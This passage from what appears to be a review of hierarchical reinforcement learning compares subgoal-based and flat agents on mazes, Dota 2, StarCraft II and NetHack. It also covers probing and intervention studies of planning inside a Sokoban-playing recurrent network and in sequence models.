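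Explicit subgoals helped with the other difficulty, choosing actions for a distant goal. Two agents learned only by imitating the recordings. One had a single policy, and the other had a higher level that predicted a subgoal and a lower level that pursued it. The agent with subgoals did significantly better on some tasks, including the eight cubes. Better value estimates cannot explain the difference, because neither agent learned values, but the hierarchical agent's second network may have contributed.

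A new method, SHARSA, combines both changes. The higher level proposes several subgoals, a value function trained with multi-step updates picks the best, and the lower level imitates recorded actions that led to similar states. SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks, but neither mastered all of them.

### What an option should represent

SHARSA's subgoals describe the entire target state, including details that may not matter. HIQL compresses its subgoals, but Zhou and Kao found that using the same compression in SAW hurt performance in the giant mazes. Wibault, Gorceix and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, set out three requirements for deciding which details to keep.

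The QSO method computes each option from only the starting state and the state $k$ steps later, so that the option represents the outcome of a stretch of behaviour and not the exact movements that produced it.

An option should also preserve every distinction that matters for choosing the best action. If two target states $g_1$ and $g_2$ get the same option in state $s$, the best actions for reaching them must be the same:

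$$\phi(s, g_1) = \phi(s, g_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \Pi^*(s, g_1) = \Pi^*(s, g_2)$$

Here φ is the network that computes the option and $\Pi^*$ is the set of best actions. HIQL can violate this rule because it learns its compression from values alone. A place 20 steps to the left and another 20 steps to the right have the same value but require opposite actions. QSO trains φ partly through the lower level's estimates of how good each action is. Wibault and colleagues prove that the rule holds if those estimates are exact.

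Finally, an option should discard distinctions that do not matter. "Two metres down" should be the same option wherever the robot stands, so that the lower level can learn it from recordings from all over the maze. QSO encourages this by also training φ through the higher level's estimates, but does not guarantee it.

To test the effect of these options, Wibault and colleagues built a version called ASO that trains its policies in the same way but uses whole states as subgoals. They also included QC, which has a single level and outputs a short sequence of actions at a time. All the methods learned from the same recordings, with four runs each:

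| Task | Flat IQL | QC | HIQL | SHARSA variant | ASO | QSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, giant maze, stitch | 0% | 0% | 54% | 72% | 68% | 68% |
| Humanoid robot, giant maze, stitch | 1% | 0% | 6% | 30% | 44% | 90% |
| Two cubes | 20% | 72% | 7% | 80% | 68% | 70% |
| 3×3 button puzzle | 100% | 81% | 48% | 85% | 76% | 72% |
| 4×4 button puzzle | 71% | 25% | 0% | 72% | 69% | 92% |
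| Average of 11 tasks | 29% | 32% | 20% | 49% | 47% | 54% |

In the giant mazes, both methods without subgoals fail almost completely, while several with subgoals do well. This is strong evidence that explicit subgoals can help an agent complete journeys much longer than any it has seen, at least compared with methods that have neither subgoals nor memory. The benefit is not general, since the flat agent gets a perfect score on the small puzzle. QSO's lead over other hierarchical methods also depends heavily on the humanoid maze. Without it, QSO and the SHARSA variant both average about 50%.

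HIQL's score of 54% with the four-legged robot in the giant stitch maze is far above its 2% in the original benchmark. Scores for the same task can vary this much between papers, so only comparisons within one paper are safe.

QSO normally chooses a new option at every step while acting. Holding each option for 13 steps lowered the success rate from 68% to 54% in the maze with the four-legged robot, and from 70% to 14% in the task with two cubes. This agrees with Liu and Jing's finding that agents do better when they stop committing to options after training. It also means that holding options for longer cannot explain why QSO works.

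QSO's two levels learned to use different information. In the same maze, 88% of the variation in the higher level's value estimates was associated with slowly changing parts of the state, while 59% of the variation in the lower level's policy was associated with fast-changing parts. The levels differ because one has a longer time horizon than the other. Designers of two-speed recurrent agents aim for a similar division, but QSO has no slow memory.

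### Building new skills from old ones

QSO learns from recordings that already contain useful behaviour. *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgentOWL, an agent that has to learn its skills by acting. It receives a difficulty-ordered list of goals, such as touching a particular object in Montezuma's Revenge, and learns an option for each. A new option can call earlier ones, so the hierarchy can have many levels.

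To keep the search manageable as options accumulate, AgentOWL learns a world model that predicts which goals will be satisfied when an option ends. A language model writes the world model as many short Python programs, and the agent learns from experience how much weight to give each. By default, the world model predicts that an option will achieve its own goal and change little else. One prediction can cover a whole option, so a plan may take only a few predictions.

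When no existing option reaches a new goal, a language model suggests an earlier goal as a useful starting point. The agent then adds an option for getting from there to the new goal and practises it. Plans from the world model guide all exploration at first, and their share gradually falls to zero, so errors in the world model need not limit the final policy.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested AgentOWL on three Atari games and a block-stacking task. They counted a skill as mastered once it succeeded in at least half of its last 100 attempts. AgentOWL mastered more skills than the other agents with less data, including several in Pitfall that no other agent mastered within five million steps. They also report that it generalised zero-shot to new situations and that the other agents could not.

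The main results count skills learned with practice, so they measure how quickly an agent builds on what it knows more than they measure what it can do without further training. The language model also contributes knowledge from outside the game, and the researchers chose and ordered the goals. The results support explicit options combined with a good model and a sensible curriculum, but do not show what the options would achieve alone.

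### What happens when memory matters

Oh and colleagues' flat agent is the only one described here with a recurrent memory. The offline comparisons are set up so that agents don't need one. In the image-based mazes, Park and colleagues coloured the floor so that an agent could tell where it was without remembering its path. Their experiments with a billion steps included Transformers, which often process long histories, but these processed a single state cut into pieces. Park and colleagues also left out some earlier hierarchical methods because those used recurrent networks or other components they considered less scalable. Wibault and colleagues assume that the agent sees the full state and that each action has a predictable result.

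The flat agents in these offline tests therefore had no memory in which an implicit temporal hierarchy could form. Their failures are evidence against flat policies that see only the current state and the goal, but not against an agent with fast and slow recurrent layers. The fetch test did include a two-speed agent, but no agent with subgoals. Kobayashi and colleagues come closer to combining the two approaches with internal reinforcement learning, which they test on longer and reordered tasks using subgoals that formed inside a sequence model.

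In the mazes with teleporters, an agent that enters a teleporter comes out at a random exit, and one exit is a dead end. Hidden information can make an environment seem random in a similar way, so these mazes give some idea of how subgoals might work when the agent cannot see everything. With short recordings of the four-legged robot, HIQL succeeded in 36% of attempts in the teleporter maze and GCIVL in 39%. In an ordinary maze of the same size, HIQL succeeded in 67% and GCIVL in 18%. HIQL's value function tends to treat a lucky exit as if the agent had chosen it. Wibault and colleagues warn that QSO and the other methods that define options by their recorded outcomes can make the same mistake.

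## Results from complex games and large agents

The flat agents in the offline tests had no memory, but some of the best-known game-playing agents are flat and have very large memories. Their results are harder to interpret because a team that spends months training one agent chooses its architecture, training time, reward and data together, and can rarely vary them one at a time. If an agent without options beats the world champions at a game, options are not necessary for playing that game well. But the win does not show that the agent succeeded because of its memory, or that options would not have helped it learn sooner.

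### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five characters, called heroes, fight to destroy the main building in each other's base. A game takes about 45 minutes, and each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. OpenAI trained its Dota 2 agent, OpenAI Five, from June 2018 to April 2019. The agent acts every 0.13 seconds, or about 20,000 times per game.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, whose network has 159 million weights, 84% of them in a single LSTM layer of 4,096 units. Five copies of the network control the five heroes, each with its own hidden state. No part of the network selects a subgoal or a skill, so OpenAI Five is a flat agent with a large memory that updates at a single rate.

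In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, by two games to none. It then played 7,257 games against the public over four days and won 99.4% of them, although it had trained only against current and past versions of itself. Many opponents gave up early, but it also won 99% of the remaining games. It could also play on mixed teams with people, which OpenAI had assumed would need dedicated training. The games used a simplified version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without a few items.

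When its Dota agent had only just begun to beat amateur teams, OpenAI (2018) wrote that researchers, including its own, had generally believed that such long games would require advances such as hierarchical reinforcement learning. After the match against OG, OpenAI wrote that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale". By then the agent had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota. The agent's success is good evidence that a flat recurrent agent can master the game with enough practice. A hierarchical agent might have needed less, but Berner and colleagues do not report training one.

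Training passed errors back through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds, compared with 100 steps for the Capture the Flag agent. The agent's value estimates had to connect actions to later rewards, and for that the discount factor matters. By the end of training, a reward 30 seconds away kept about 96% of its value, whereas in Capture the Flag it kept about 1%. Berner and colleagues tested the effect of this setting by resuming training from a skilled agent with different time horizons, defined as

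$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma}$$

where $T$ is the 0.13 seconds between actions. Longer horizons gave higher win rates against the original agent, up to the longest ones tested, 6 to 12 minutes, although the gains became smaller. This is a rare controlled result for an agent of this size, and it concerns the learning objective, not the architecture.

The designers also reduced the need for memory. When an enemy hero went out of sight, the agent's input repeated the last observation of that hero, so the LSTM did not have to store it. Scripts decided which items to buy, and the reward included points for kills and resources. In a simpler one-on-one version of the game, an agent rewarded only for winning or losing learned about ten times more slowly and reached a lower skill level.

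One training method resembled a subgoal. OpenAI randomly assigned each hero to certain lanes, the main routes across the map, and penalised it for leaving them before a randomly chosen time. The final agent's input still included these assignments. They pass the naming, training and holding tests because they were a named variable, had their own training signal and stayed in place for many steps. But no higher level chose them. They were meant to make the agent explore, much like the randomly drawn goals in Nachum and colleagues' Explore & Exploit agent.

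### Reading future objectives from memory

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, studied what took the place of explicit hierarchy in the agent. They trained small networks, called decoders, on the LSTM's state to predict future events, such as whether a hero would help destroy a particular tower.

Training used 34-second pieces of each game, so an event could fall outside the piece. Raiman and colleagues therefore gave each moment a target that depends on the next one:

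$$y_t = \max(\gamma\, y_{t+1},\; x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is 1 if the event happens on the next frame and 0 otherwise, and γ = 1 − 1/900. An event 60 seconds away gives a target of about 0.61, and one 90 seconds away gives about 0.47. At the end of a piece, the decoder's prediction replaces the unknown future.

The decoders found evidence of objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead, and they could predict further ahead from later versions of the agent. In the second game against OG, they predicted an attack on a tower at the top of the map. The team approached it 27 seconds later, and by then the decoders also predicted an attack on a tower in the enemy base. When an enemy hero came to defend that tower, the second prediction disappeared. Training the decoders did not change the agent's own weights, so it cannot have put the information in the agent.

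The LSTM's state therefore contained information about what would happen later in the game, but this is weaker evidence that it contained a plan. A spectator can often guess the next target from the heroes' positions, and Raiman and colleagues do not compare their decoders with decoders given only the current observation. The decoders also predicted which of the agent's buildings the enemy would destroy, and those predictions cannot have come from the agent's plans. Because the decoders had several layers, they may have computed some of the answers themselves instead of reading them directly from the LSTM's state. A stronger test would alter the state and check whether the heroes changed targets. Han and colleagues ran a similar test when they held the slow layer of their robot's network fixed.

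### AlphaStar

DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a game in which each player builds an economy and an army over thousands of actions. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, report that it reached the top human league with all three factions and ranked above 99.8% of rated players. AlphaStar also has an LSTM at its core, but its training used much more human play.

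AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players using 971,000 recorded games. Its policy can take an extra input, $z$, that summarises the player's strategy in one of those games. It lists the first 20 units and buildings the player made, and the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. In some of the later reinforcement learning, the agent received a randomly chosen $z$ and an extra reward for following it.

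Vinyals and colleagues added this input to help the agent explore. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units usually does worse when it first tries air units, because building them and using them well takes thousands of suitable actions. Rewarding the agent for following a human strategy keeps it practising that strategy until the strategy becomes useful.

They measured the value of human data in a smaller experiment with one map, one pairing of factions and shorter training:

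| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the imitating agent | 1,400 |
| The same, with strategy statistics added | 1,540 |

The strategy statistics added 140 Elo points. Under the usual Elo formula, a player with a 140-point advantage should win about 69% of games. The penalty for departing from human play added 380 points, so the statistics helped but were not the main benefit of human data. The experiment also does not separate the effect of giving the agent the statistics as input from the effect of rewarding it for following them.

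AlphaStar's training was closer to an explicit hierarchy than its play was. During training, $z$ specified a strategy for the whole game and came with its own reward. But $z$ came from a human recording, not from a higher level of the agent, and AlphaStar played its ranked games without it. Klissarov and colleagues cite this work as an example of temporal structure from human experts making learning easier, which fits its training. Raiman and colleagues cite AlphaStar as a success without explicit hierarchy, which fits its play. Zhou and Kao's SAW similarly uses subgoals in training and a flat policy afterwards.

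AlphaStar also has a simple form of temporal abstraction that doesn't use skills. With each action, it outputs how long to wait before its next observation. The wait averages 370 milliseconds but can last several seconds.

### NetHack and a hierarchy taken from a program

NetHack is a dungeon game with more than 50 levels, which are different in every game. Successful games often take 10,000 to 100,000 steps, and a single mistake can end the game. Players score points for things such as going deeper, killing monsters and collecting gold, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the player is close to winning.

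At a 2021 NetHack competition, hand-written programs achieved more than four times the median score of neural agents. The winning program, AutoAscend, had an explicit hierarchy of eleven strategies, with hand-written rules for switching between them. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (*NetHack is Hard to Hack*, 2023) tested whether that hierarchy could help a neural network. They modified AutoAscend to record which strategy produced each action, collected about three billion steps of play, and trained networks to imitate AutoAscend.

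The flat networks predicted only the next action. The hierarchical ones first predicted the current strategy and then used a separate output network for that strategy to choose the action. Some of the networks also continued training with reinforcement learning. Their mean scores were:

| Network and training | Flat | With strategies |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, imitation | 658 | 931 |
| LSTM, imitation and reinforcement learning | 1,204 | 1,551 |
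| Transformer with LSTM, imitation | 1,318 | 1,151 |
| Transformer with LSTM, imitation and reinforcement learning | 1,326 | 1,346 |

The strategies helped the LSTM but hurt the transformer when it learned by imitation alone. Piterbarg and colleagues' explanation is that the LSTM had trouble fitting the data, whereas the transformer was already overfitting. Giving the flat LSTM a larger output network did not help, so the extra weights do not explain the gain. However, only the hierarchical networks learned from the strategy labels, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the structure from that of the additional information. Oh and colleagues' comparison with a flat agent had a similar problem.

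AutoAscend averaged 8,556 points, more than five times the best network. That network could choose from the same eleven strategies, so the hierarchy alone cannot explain the program's success. The rules inside each strategy and the rules for switching between them must account for much of it. Piterbarg and colleagues trained every network for 48 hours on a single processor, but they found that more demonstrations and larger models alone would not close the gap.

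### Options over 30 billion steps

*Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025) introduced SOL, a method that makes much larger training runs with options possible. Older hierarchical methods are slow to train. On NetHack, HIRO processed 55 steps per second and option-critic 75, compared with 50,000 for a flat agent. SOL processed 43,000, partly because one network contains the higher level and all the options, which lets it handle many of them in parallel.

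Each option has its own reward. In NetHack, one option learns to increase the game score and the other to increase the character's health, while the higher level learns from the score alone. The higher level chooses an option and how many steps to run it (2, 4, 8 and so on). It did not collapse to always choosing the shortest length. Henaff and colleagues point out that running an option once for eight steps earns roughly the same return as running it twice for four, and a bonus for varied choices keeps the longer lengths in use.

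All the NetHack agents had a gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM, and trained for 30 billion steps. The experiment is therefore a direct comparison between explicit options and a flat recurrent agent. It also separates the hierarchy from the extra rewards:

| | Score reward only | Score and health rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Flat agent | Baseline | About the same as the baseline |
| Agent with options | About the same as the baseline | Better than all the others, and still improving at the end |

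Neither the hierarchy nor the health reward helped alone. A flat agent has to combine the two rewards, so rewarding health discourages it from fighting. With options, the health reward affects only the option for recovering health, so the agent can fight freely and recover when the higher level switches to that option.

A smaller task shows the same effect. The agent fights a crowd of zombies and has to retreat to a temple whenever its health is low. Full recovery can take more than 100 steps and brings no immediate reward. The other agents stopped improving at about five kills, while SOL continued to improve.

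The discount factor may have contributed to the flat agents' difficulty. It was 0.99 for all of these agents, so a reward 100 steps away kept 37% of its value, compared with about 98% at OpenAI Five's final setting. A longer horizon helped OpenAI Five, so it might also have made flat NetHack agents more likely to stop and recover.

The designers supplied the option rewards, which is a considerable advantage, although the flat agent with both rewards had the same information. In the zombie task and another small task, Henaff and colleagues replaced most of these rewards with learned ones that encourage the options to visit different states. The agent learned more slowly but reached a similar final score, well above the flat agent's.

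With enough training, flat agents also solved all the standard point mazes that Henaff and colleagues tried. Hierarchy made a difference only in a maze they designed, where the goal is just behind a wall and the agent is rewarded for getting closer to it. To reach the goal, the agent first has to move away and lose reward. SOL, with options for moving in each direction, succeeded about 70% of the time, while the flat agents never did, even with more training.

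Henaff and colleagues also found no independent implementation of FeUdal Networks that reproduced its published results. The older experiments that removed the meaning from its goals are still informative, but this makes them weaker evidence.

### Director against flat agents with a world model

In Hafner and colleagues' comparison of Director with DreamerV2, both agents also have a recurrent memory in their world models. They tested the agents on tasks that give a reward only at the end. In one set, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through mazes using its camera and joint sensors, without a map or information about its position. In another, the agent had to step on coloured pads in the right order.

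Director outperformed DreamerV2 on these tasks, especially the longer ones. It also outperformed Plan2Explore, a flat agent that combines a world model with an exploration bonus, so an exploration bonus alone does not explain its success. However, the two agents' bonuses measure unfamiliarity differently, and holding a goal for eight steps also changes how an agent explores. The results support exploring with subgoals, but they do not show that subgoals improve what an agent learns from the same experience.

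On standard benchmarks, including Atari games and DeepMind Lab, Director learned successfully even when its lower level received no task reward. It performed about as well as DreamerV2, a flat agent, only when the lower level received that reward too. Subgoals therefore clearly helped when rewards were sparse, but not on ordinary tasks where the flat agent already learned well.

### Language models with skills and sub-agents

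Many of the strongest agents in 2026 are language models trained partly by reinforcement learning. On a long task, such a model can write a plan and assign parts of it to other models, called sub-agents. A written subtask passes the naming test, and it passes the holding test if the sub-agent works on it until it reports back. Whether it passes the training test depends on whether the sub-agent learned from a reward for its own subtask or only from the final result. A single model can also write a plan and follow it, so a written plan alone does not mean the agent has two levels.

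Besides changing how decisions are structured, delegation can increase the total computation, because several sub-agents can use more than one model. Each sub-agent can also work with a shorter record of what has happened so far. To isolate the effect of separating planning from execution, an experiment would need to compare the sub-agents with a single model that has the same tools and total computation.

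Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, tested a simpler division of labour in NetHack, with one language model choosing what to do and ordinary code carrying it out. Their library contains 78 hand-written skills, such as exploring a level or fighting a nearby monster. A skill ends when it has finished or when something unexpected happens, such as the character losing health. They say that, to their knowledge, no earlier study had compared single actions, skills and a mixture of both for language agents on long tasks. They tested 14 models without further training, and the averages were:

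| | Single actions | Skills and actions | Skills only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress through the game | 0.69% | 1.88% | 1.98% |
| Game score | 84 | 291 | 318 |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |

The skills nearly tripled progress and reduced the cost by 86%. Larger models generally benefited more. In the Llama family, skills multiplied the depth reached by 1.7 for a 3-billion-parameter model and by 3.0 for a 70-billion-parameter one. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, reached the fourth dungeon level in 84% of games with skills and in 3% without them.

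Much of this gain may come from the knowledge people had already put into the code about how to explore and fight. The experiment shows that good ready-made skills help a language model, but not that the model could discover them. The skills also didn't cover everything. When Cupiał and colleagues removed groups of skills, agents that could also use primitive actions generally lost less performance. Klissarov and colleagues' example of the sticking door also illustrates why agents need to be able to fall back on primitive actions.

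Cupiał and colleagues also trained two smaller models by reinforcement learning. Over the same number of updates, the average gain in dungeon depth was 7.2 times as large with skills as with single actions, and 8.6 times as large with both skills and single actions. But they matched the number of decisions rather than game steps. One skill can cover many steps, so the agents with skills probably saw much more of the game during training.

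These agents are still far from finishing NetHack, which Cupiał and colleagues called a longstanding challenge in September 2026. GPT-5 was more than a year old by then, so the scores do not measure what the newest models can do. The average score of 318 is also far below AutoAscend's 8,556, although the two evaluations used different settings.

Better memory can also help language models with long tasks. *PRO-LONG* (2026) tested a log-based memory system on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of games, with three newer models (GPT 5.5, Opus 4.6 and Fable 5). The system raised performance by 15.7 to 21.0 percentage points over a coding agent without the log. Practical systems often combine such memory with skills. Glyphbox, a NetHack system that *PRO-LONG* uses for comparison, gives a model ready-made commands for finding paths and exploring, and also keeps written notes and limits how much old material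 the model sees. If such a system outperforms a plain language model, the cause could be the skills, the memory or both.

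## Plans and subgoals found inside trained networks

A high score does not show whether a flat agent has formed a plan, because well-learned reactions can produce the same behavior. Raiman and colleagues found signs of future objectives in OpenAI Five's memory but did not alter that memory. Other researchers have both read and altered the activity of a recurrent network that learned the puzzle Sokoban from reward and of sequence models that learned by imitating experts.

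### Reading a fact and changing it

A linear probe computes a score for each possible answer as a weighted sum of the numbers in a network's internal activity. To train one, researchers record the activity while the agent plays and label each moment with the correct answer. To look for a plan, they take the labels from later in the same episode. For example, they may train the probe to predict from the activity at step 10 which way a box will move at step 40.

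An accurate probe does not prove that the network uses the fact the probe predicts. The probe may be computing the answer from the current observation, so researchers often train a second probe on the observation alone and compare the two. The fact may also coincide with something else the network represents. If the exit of a maze is always in the north, a probe for "heading for the exit" will work on any network that keeps track of north, even one that does not represent exits.

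An intervention tests use directly. Researchers change the activity so that the probe gives a different answer, let the agent continue, and check whether its behaviour changes to match. If they change "left" to "right" and the agent then goes right, the activity they changed affects its actions. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, made the smallest change that raises an answer's score to a chosen level α:

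$$h' = h + \frac{\max(0,\; \alpha - w \cdot h)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Here $h$ is the activity and $w$ is the probe's weight vector for that answer. If the score is 10, α is 30 and $\lVert w \rVert^2$ is 4, the formula adds $5w$, which raises the score by 20. If the score is already above α, nothing changes.

Any large change to the network can affect what an agent does, so careful researchers also try random changes of the same size. A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the network may store the same fact in several places and the researchers may have changed only one.

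### A flat agent that benefits from waiting

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent sees the whole board, so it does not need to remember earlier observations, but a recurrent memory can still help by storing unfinished work, such as part of a plan.

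Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained DRC, a type of LSTM, on this game. Its hidden state has the same layout as the board, so each square has its own set of numbers. The version that later studies examined most closely has three layers and runs all of them three times before each action. DRC has no variable for a subgoal or a plan, no built-in model of the game and no layer that updates more slowly than the others.

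After a billion steps, DRC solved 99% of test levels. An ordinary LSTM, also with three layers and three repeats, solved 74%, so the layout of the memory made a large difference. I2A, an agent that predicts the results of its actions with an explicit model, solved 84%. When Guez and colleagues made the task longer by raising the number of boxes from four to seven, without further training, DRC's performance dropped by only 3.5%, compared with a 34% drop reported in earlier work for I2A.

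When trained agents had to wait for up to ten steps before their first move, DRC solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, but an ordinary LSTM did not improve. DRC was apparently doing something useful during the wait, although it is not possible to tell what from its behaviour alone.

### Finding the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the agent's plan by applying two probes to every square of the board. One predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter the square, and the other predicted the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. Either probe could also predict that the event would never happen. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square, and both did far better than probes that received the board itself. The predictions,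 drawn as arrows across the whole board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

To test whether the agent followed these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and a direction vector at the start of the long one. When they did this in the third layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random vectors of similar size. In levels with two routes for a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. The levels were simple, however. The researchers made 25 designs of each type by hand, then rotated and reflected them.

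Taufeeque and colleagues used harder, standard levels. Their box probe predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. They also trained probes for other facts, including which box and which target would come next. The F1 score in the table measures how accurately a probe finds each answer, with 100 as a perfect score:

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Interventions that changed the action as intended |
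|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box was slightly more accurate than the probe for the agent's direction, but changing either reading rarely changed what the agent did. Changing the box-direction reading worked much more often. Many of the failures came from trying to force a push that would have made the level unsolvable. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without creating an obvious dead end.

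The plan also explains the benefit of waiting. During the extra steps, the routes the probes found became longer and more accurate. Without forced waiting, the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, and its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times. Six forced waiting steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles, which suggests that the agent had learned to walk in circles to gain time. Bush and colleagues found that the plan became readable during training around the time the agent began to benefit from waiting.

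### Path channels

Probes combine many numbers, so they show what information is present but not how the network stores it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected the network's 96 channels one by one, where each channel is a single map of the board within the hidden state. They found that 59 store planned moves, and called these path channels. For example, a high value at one square of a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

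They tested this by clearing what a channel had carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute the channel from the current board. Clearing all the path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Clearing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not explain the difference. The agent could see the entire board throughout, so its success depended on work it had stored over several steps.

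Some path channels represent moves up to about ten steps ahead, and others represent moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. This separation matters when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channel holds the plan for the second push until the first is over, and then the plan moves into a short-term channel. DRC learned to store the near and distant future separately, although all its layers update at the same rate. Designers of two-speed agents instead build in different update rates, for a partly similar purpose.

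The network's weights show how it builds a route:

1. Some weights detect boxes and targets and start short pieces of route beside them.
2. Others extend these pieces one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Going straight is favoured over turning.
3. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it, so that another route can grow.
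4. If two directions compete at a square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed parts of this account by intervening on the network. When they cut the connections through which two directions compete, both routes stayed active. They also found long- and short-term path channels and the same kinds of weights in four other networks from separate training runs.

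Whether this process counts as search depends on the definition. Bush and colleagues describe it as similar to a search that works from both ends and evaluates the routes it finds. The 2024 probe study tentatively concluded that the network does not search, because it found no estimate in the network of how good each plan was. The later account of the weights partly reconciles these views, since routes compete and one wins, but the network does not seem to compare their lengths. When the researchers started it with two unfinished routes of 13 and 7 squares, each needing two more, it chose the longer one. Shorter routes normally win because the network finishes them first.

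The researchers also used this analysis to help the network solve a much larger level. DRC had trained on 10×10 boards, including the outer walls. It could solve one level at 20×20 but failed when the researchers enlarged that level to 30×30 or 40×40, because the values in the path channels faded as the route grew. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2 let it solve the 40×40 version, though stronger scaling could trap the plan in a loop. This is good evidence that the researchers understood the mechanism, but it is not zero-shot generalisation by the original agent, since they had to change its weights.

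### Does a plan of single moves count as hierarchy?

DRC's plan is long-range structure that formed during training, so it meets the broad definition of implicit hierarchy. Whether the plan involves temporal abstraction is less clear, because the path channels store each push separately. An option such as "take this box to that target" would treat a whole series of pushes as one unit.

The network's planning is partly divided into levels. The plan for the boxes leaves out the walking between pushes, and other channels compute how the agent should reach the box. A single planned push can therefore stand for several primitive actions, much as a subgoal does. Information about the next box and the next target would look most like subgoals, but behaviour hardly changed when researchers altered it. The network may have stored this information in a form that the probes missed, or it may produce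 the order of the boxes without representing it as a separate choice.

The best evidence for subgoals in a recurrent agent trained on reward still comes from Han and colleagues' two-wheeled robot, which consistently pursued one target while they held its slow layer fixed. The DRC results show that a single-speed memory can hold a detailed plan and that the agent acts on it, but not that such a memory will divide a task into reusable parts.

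### Subgoals in models that learned to predict actions

The sequence models that Kobayashi and colleagues trained come closer to having reusable parts. Each task was to visit colours in a set order, and a wrong colour ended the episode. The grid world had eight colours, which always came in the same four pairs, so each pair was one subgoal. The models trained on 16 tasks of three subgoals each, and the test task had six subgoals. In a second environment, a simulated four-legged robot had to visit single colours, three in training and four in the test. In both tests, none of the transitions between subgoals had appeared in the training tasks.

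The grid-world model was a transformer, and the robot's model was a state-space model, a type of recurrent network. In the grid world, a probe identified the current subgoal with about 50% accuracy from the middle layers onwards, compared with about 30% in the early layers and 25% for guessing among the four subgoals. Some errors are unavoidable, because an agent's first steps towards red may also take it towards green. The probe's predictions became more confident as the agent moved and its destination became clearer.

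To test whether they could also trigger a subgoal, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a matrix $U$ for each one and used it to change the model's activity $e$ at every step:

$$e \leftarrow e + Ue$$

They then applied the matrices in the order that the test task required. The frozen base model completed the longer, recombined tasks with a high success rate. The matrices worked best near the middle of the network, while the probes continued to work well in later layers. This is probably because the later layers turn the subgoal into individual actions, so changing the subgoal there comes too late.

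This is a zero-shot test of whether the model can carry out familiar subgoals in new combinations, since neither the model nor the matrices had trained on those combinations. But the researchers supplied the labels in the correct order, so the model did not have to select the next subgoal. Training a matrix to produce a behaviour also differs from changing a probe's reading. It shows that the frozen model can pursue a subgoal on command, but the matrix may act through activity that the model does not normally use for that subgoal.

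### A gate that finds when subgoals change

The next step was to remove the labels. Kobayashi and colleagues added a second network, the metacontroller, which produces a short code $z_t$ of eight numbers and turns it into a matrix like those above. A gate $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1 decides whether to keep the old code or accept a new proposal $\tilde{z}_t$:

$$z_t = \beta_t \tilde{z}_t + (1 - \beta_t) z_{t-1}$$

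When $\beta_t = 0$, the code stays unchanged, and when $\beta_t = 1$, the new proposal replaces it. The gate uses arithmetic similar to that of an LSTM's gates, but its role is similar to that of an option's termination function.

During this stage of training, the part that proposes codes receives the entire recording, including later steps, because it could not otherwise infer at the first step whether the expert was heading for red or green. The gate receives only past and present steps, so it can still work when the agent acts on its own.

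The metacontroller learns to improve the base model's predictions of the expert's actions, with a penalty for proposals that differ from random noise:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_t \left[ -\ln p(a_t) + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu_t, \Sigma_t) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big) \right]$$

The first term is small when the model gives the expert's action $a_t$ a high probability. The second is the KL divergence between the distribution of proposed codes and a standard normal distribution, weighted here by α. This penalty favors holding a code over several steps. Suppose an informative proposal adds 3 units to the penalty. If the gate accepts one proposal and stays closed for the next 19 steps, the ignored proposals can be pure noise, which adds nothing, so the total is 3. Sending a new informative code at all 20 steps would bring the total to 60.

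After training, the gate was almost always close to 0 or 1, and it opened when the expert moved on to the next subgoal. No term in the loss directly rewarded rare switching. The option-critic, by contrast, needed an added margin to stop its options from shrinking to a single step.

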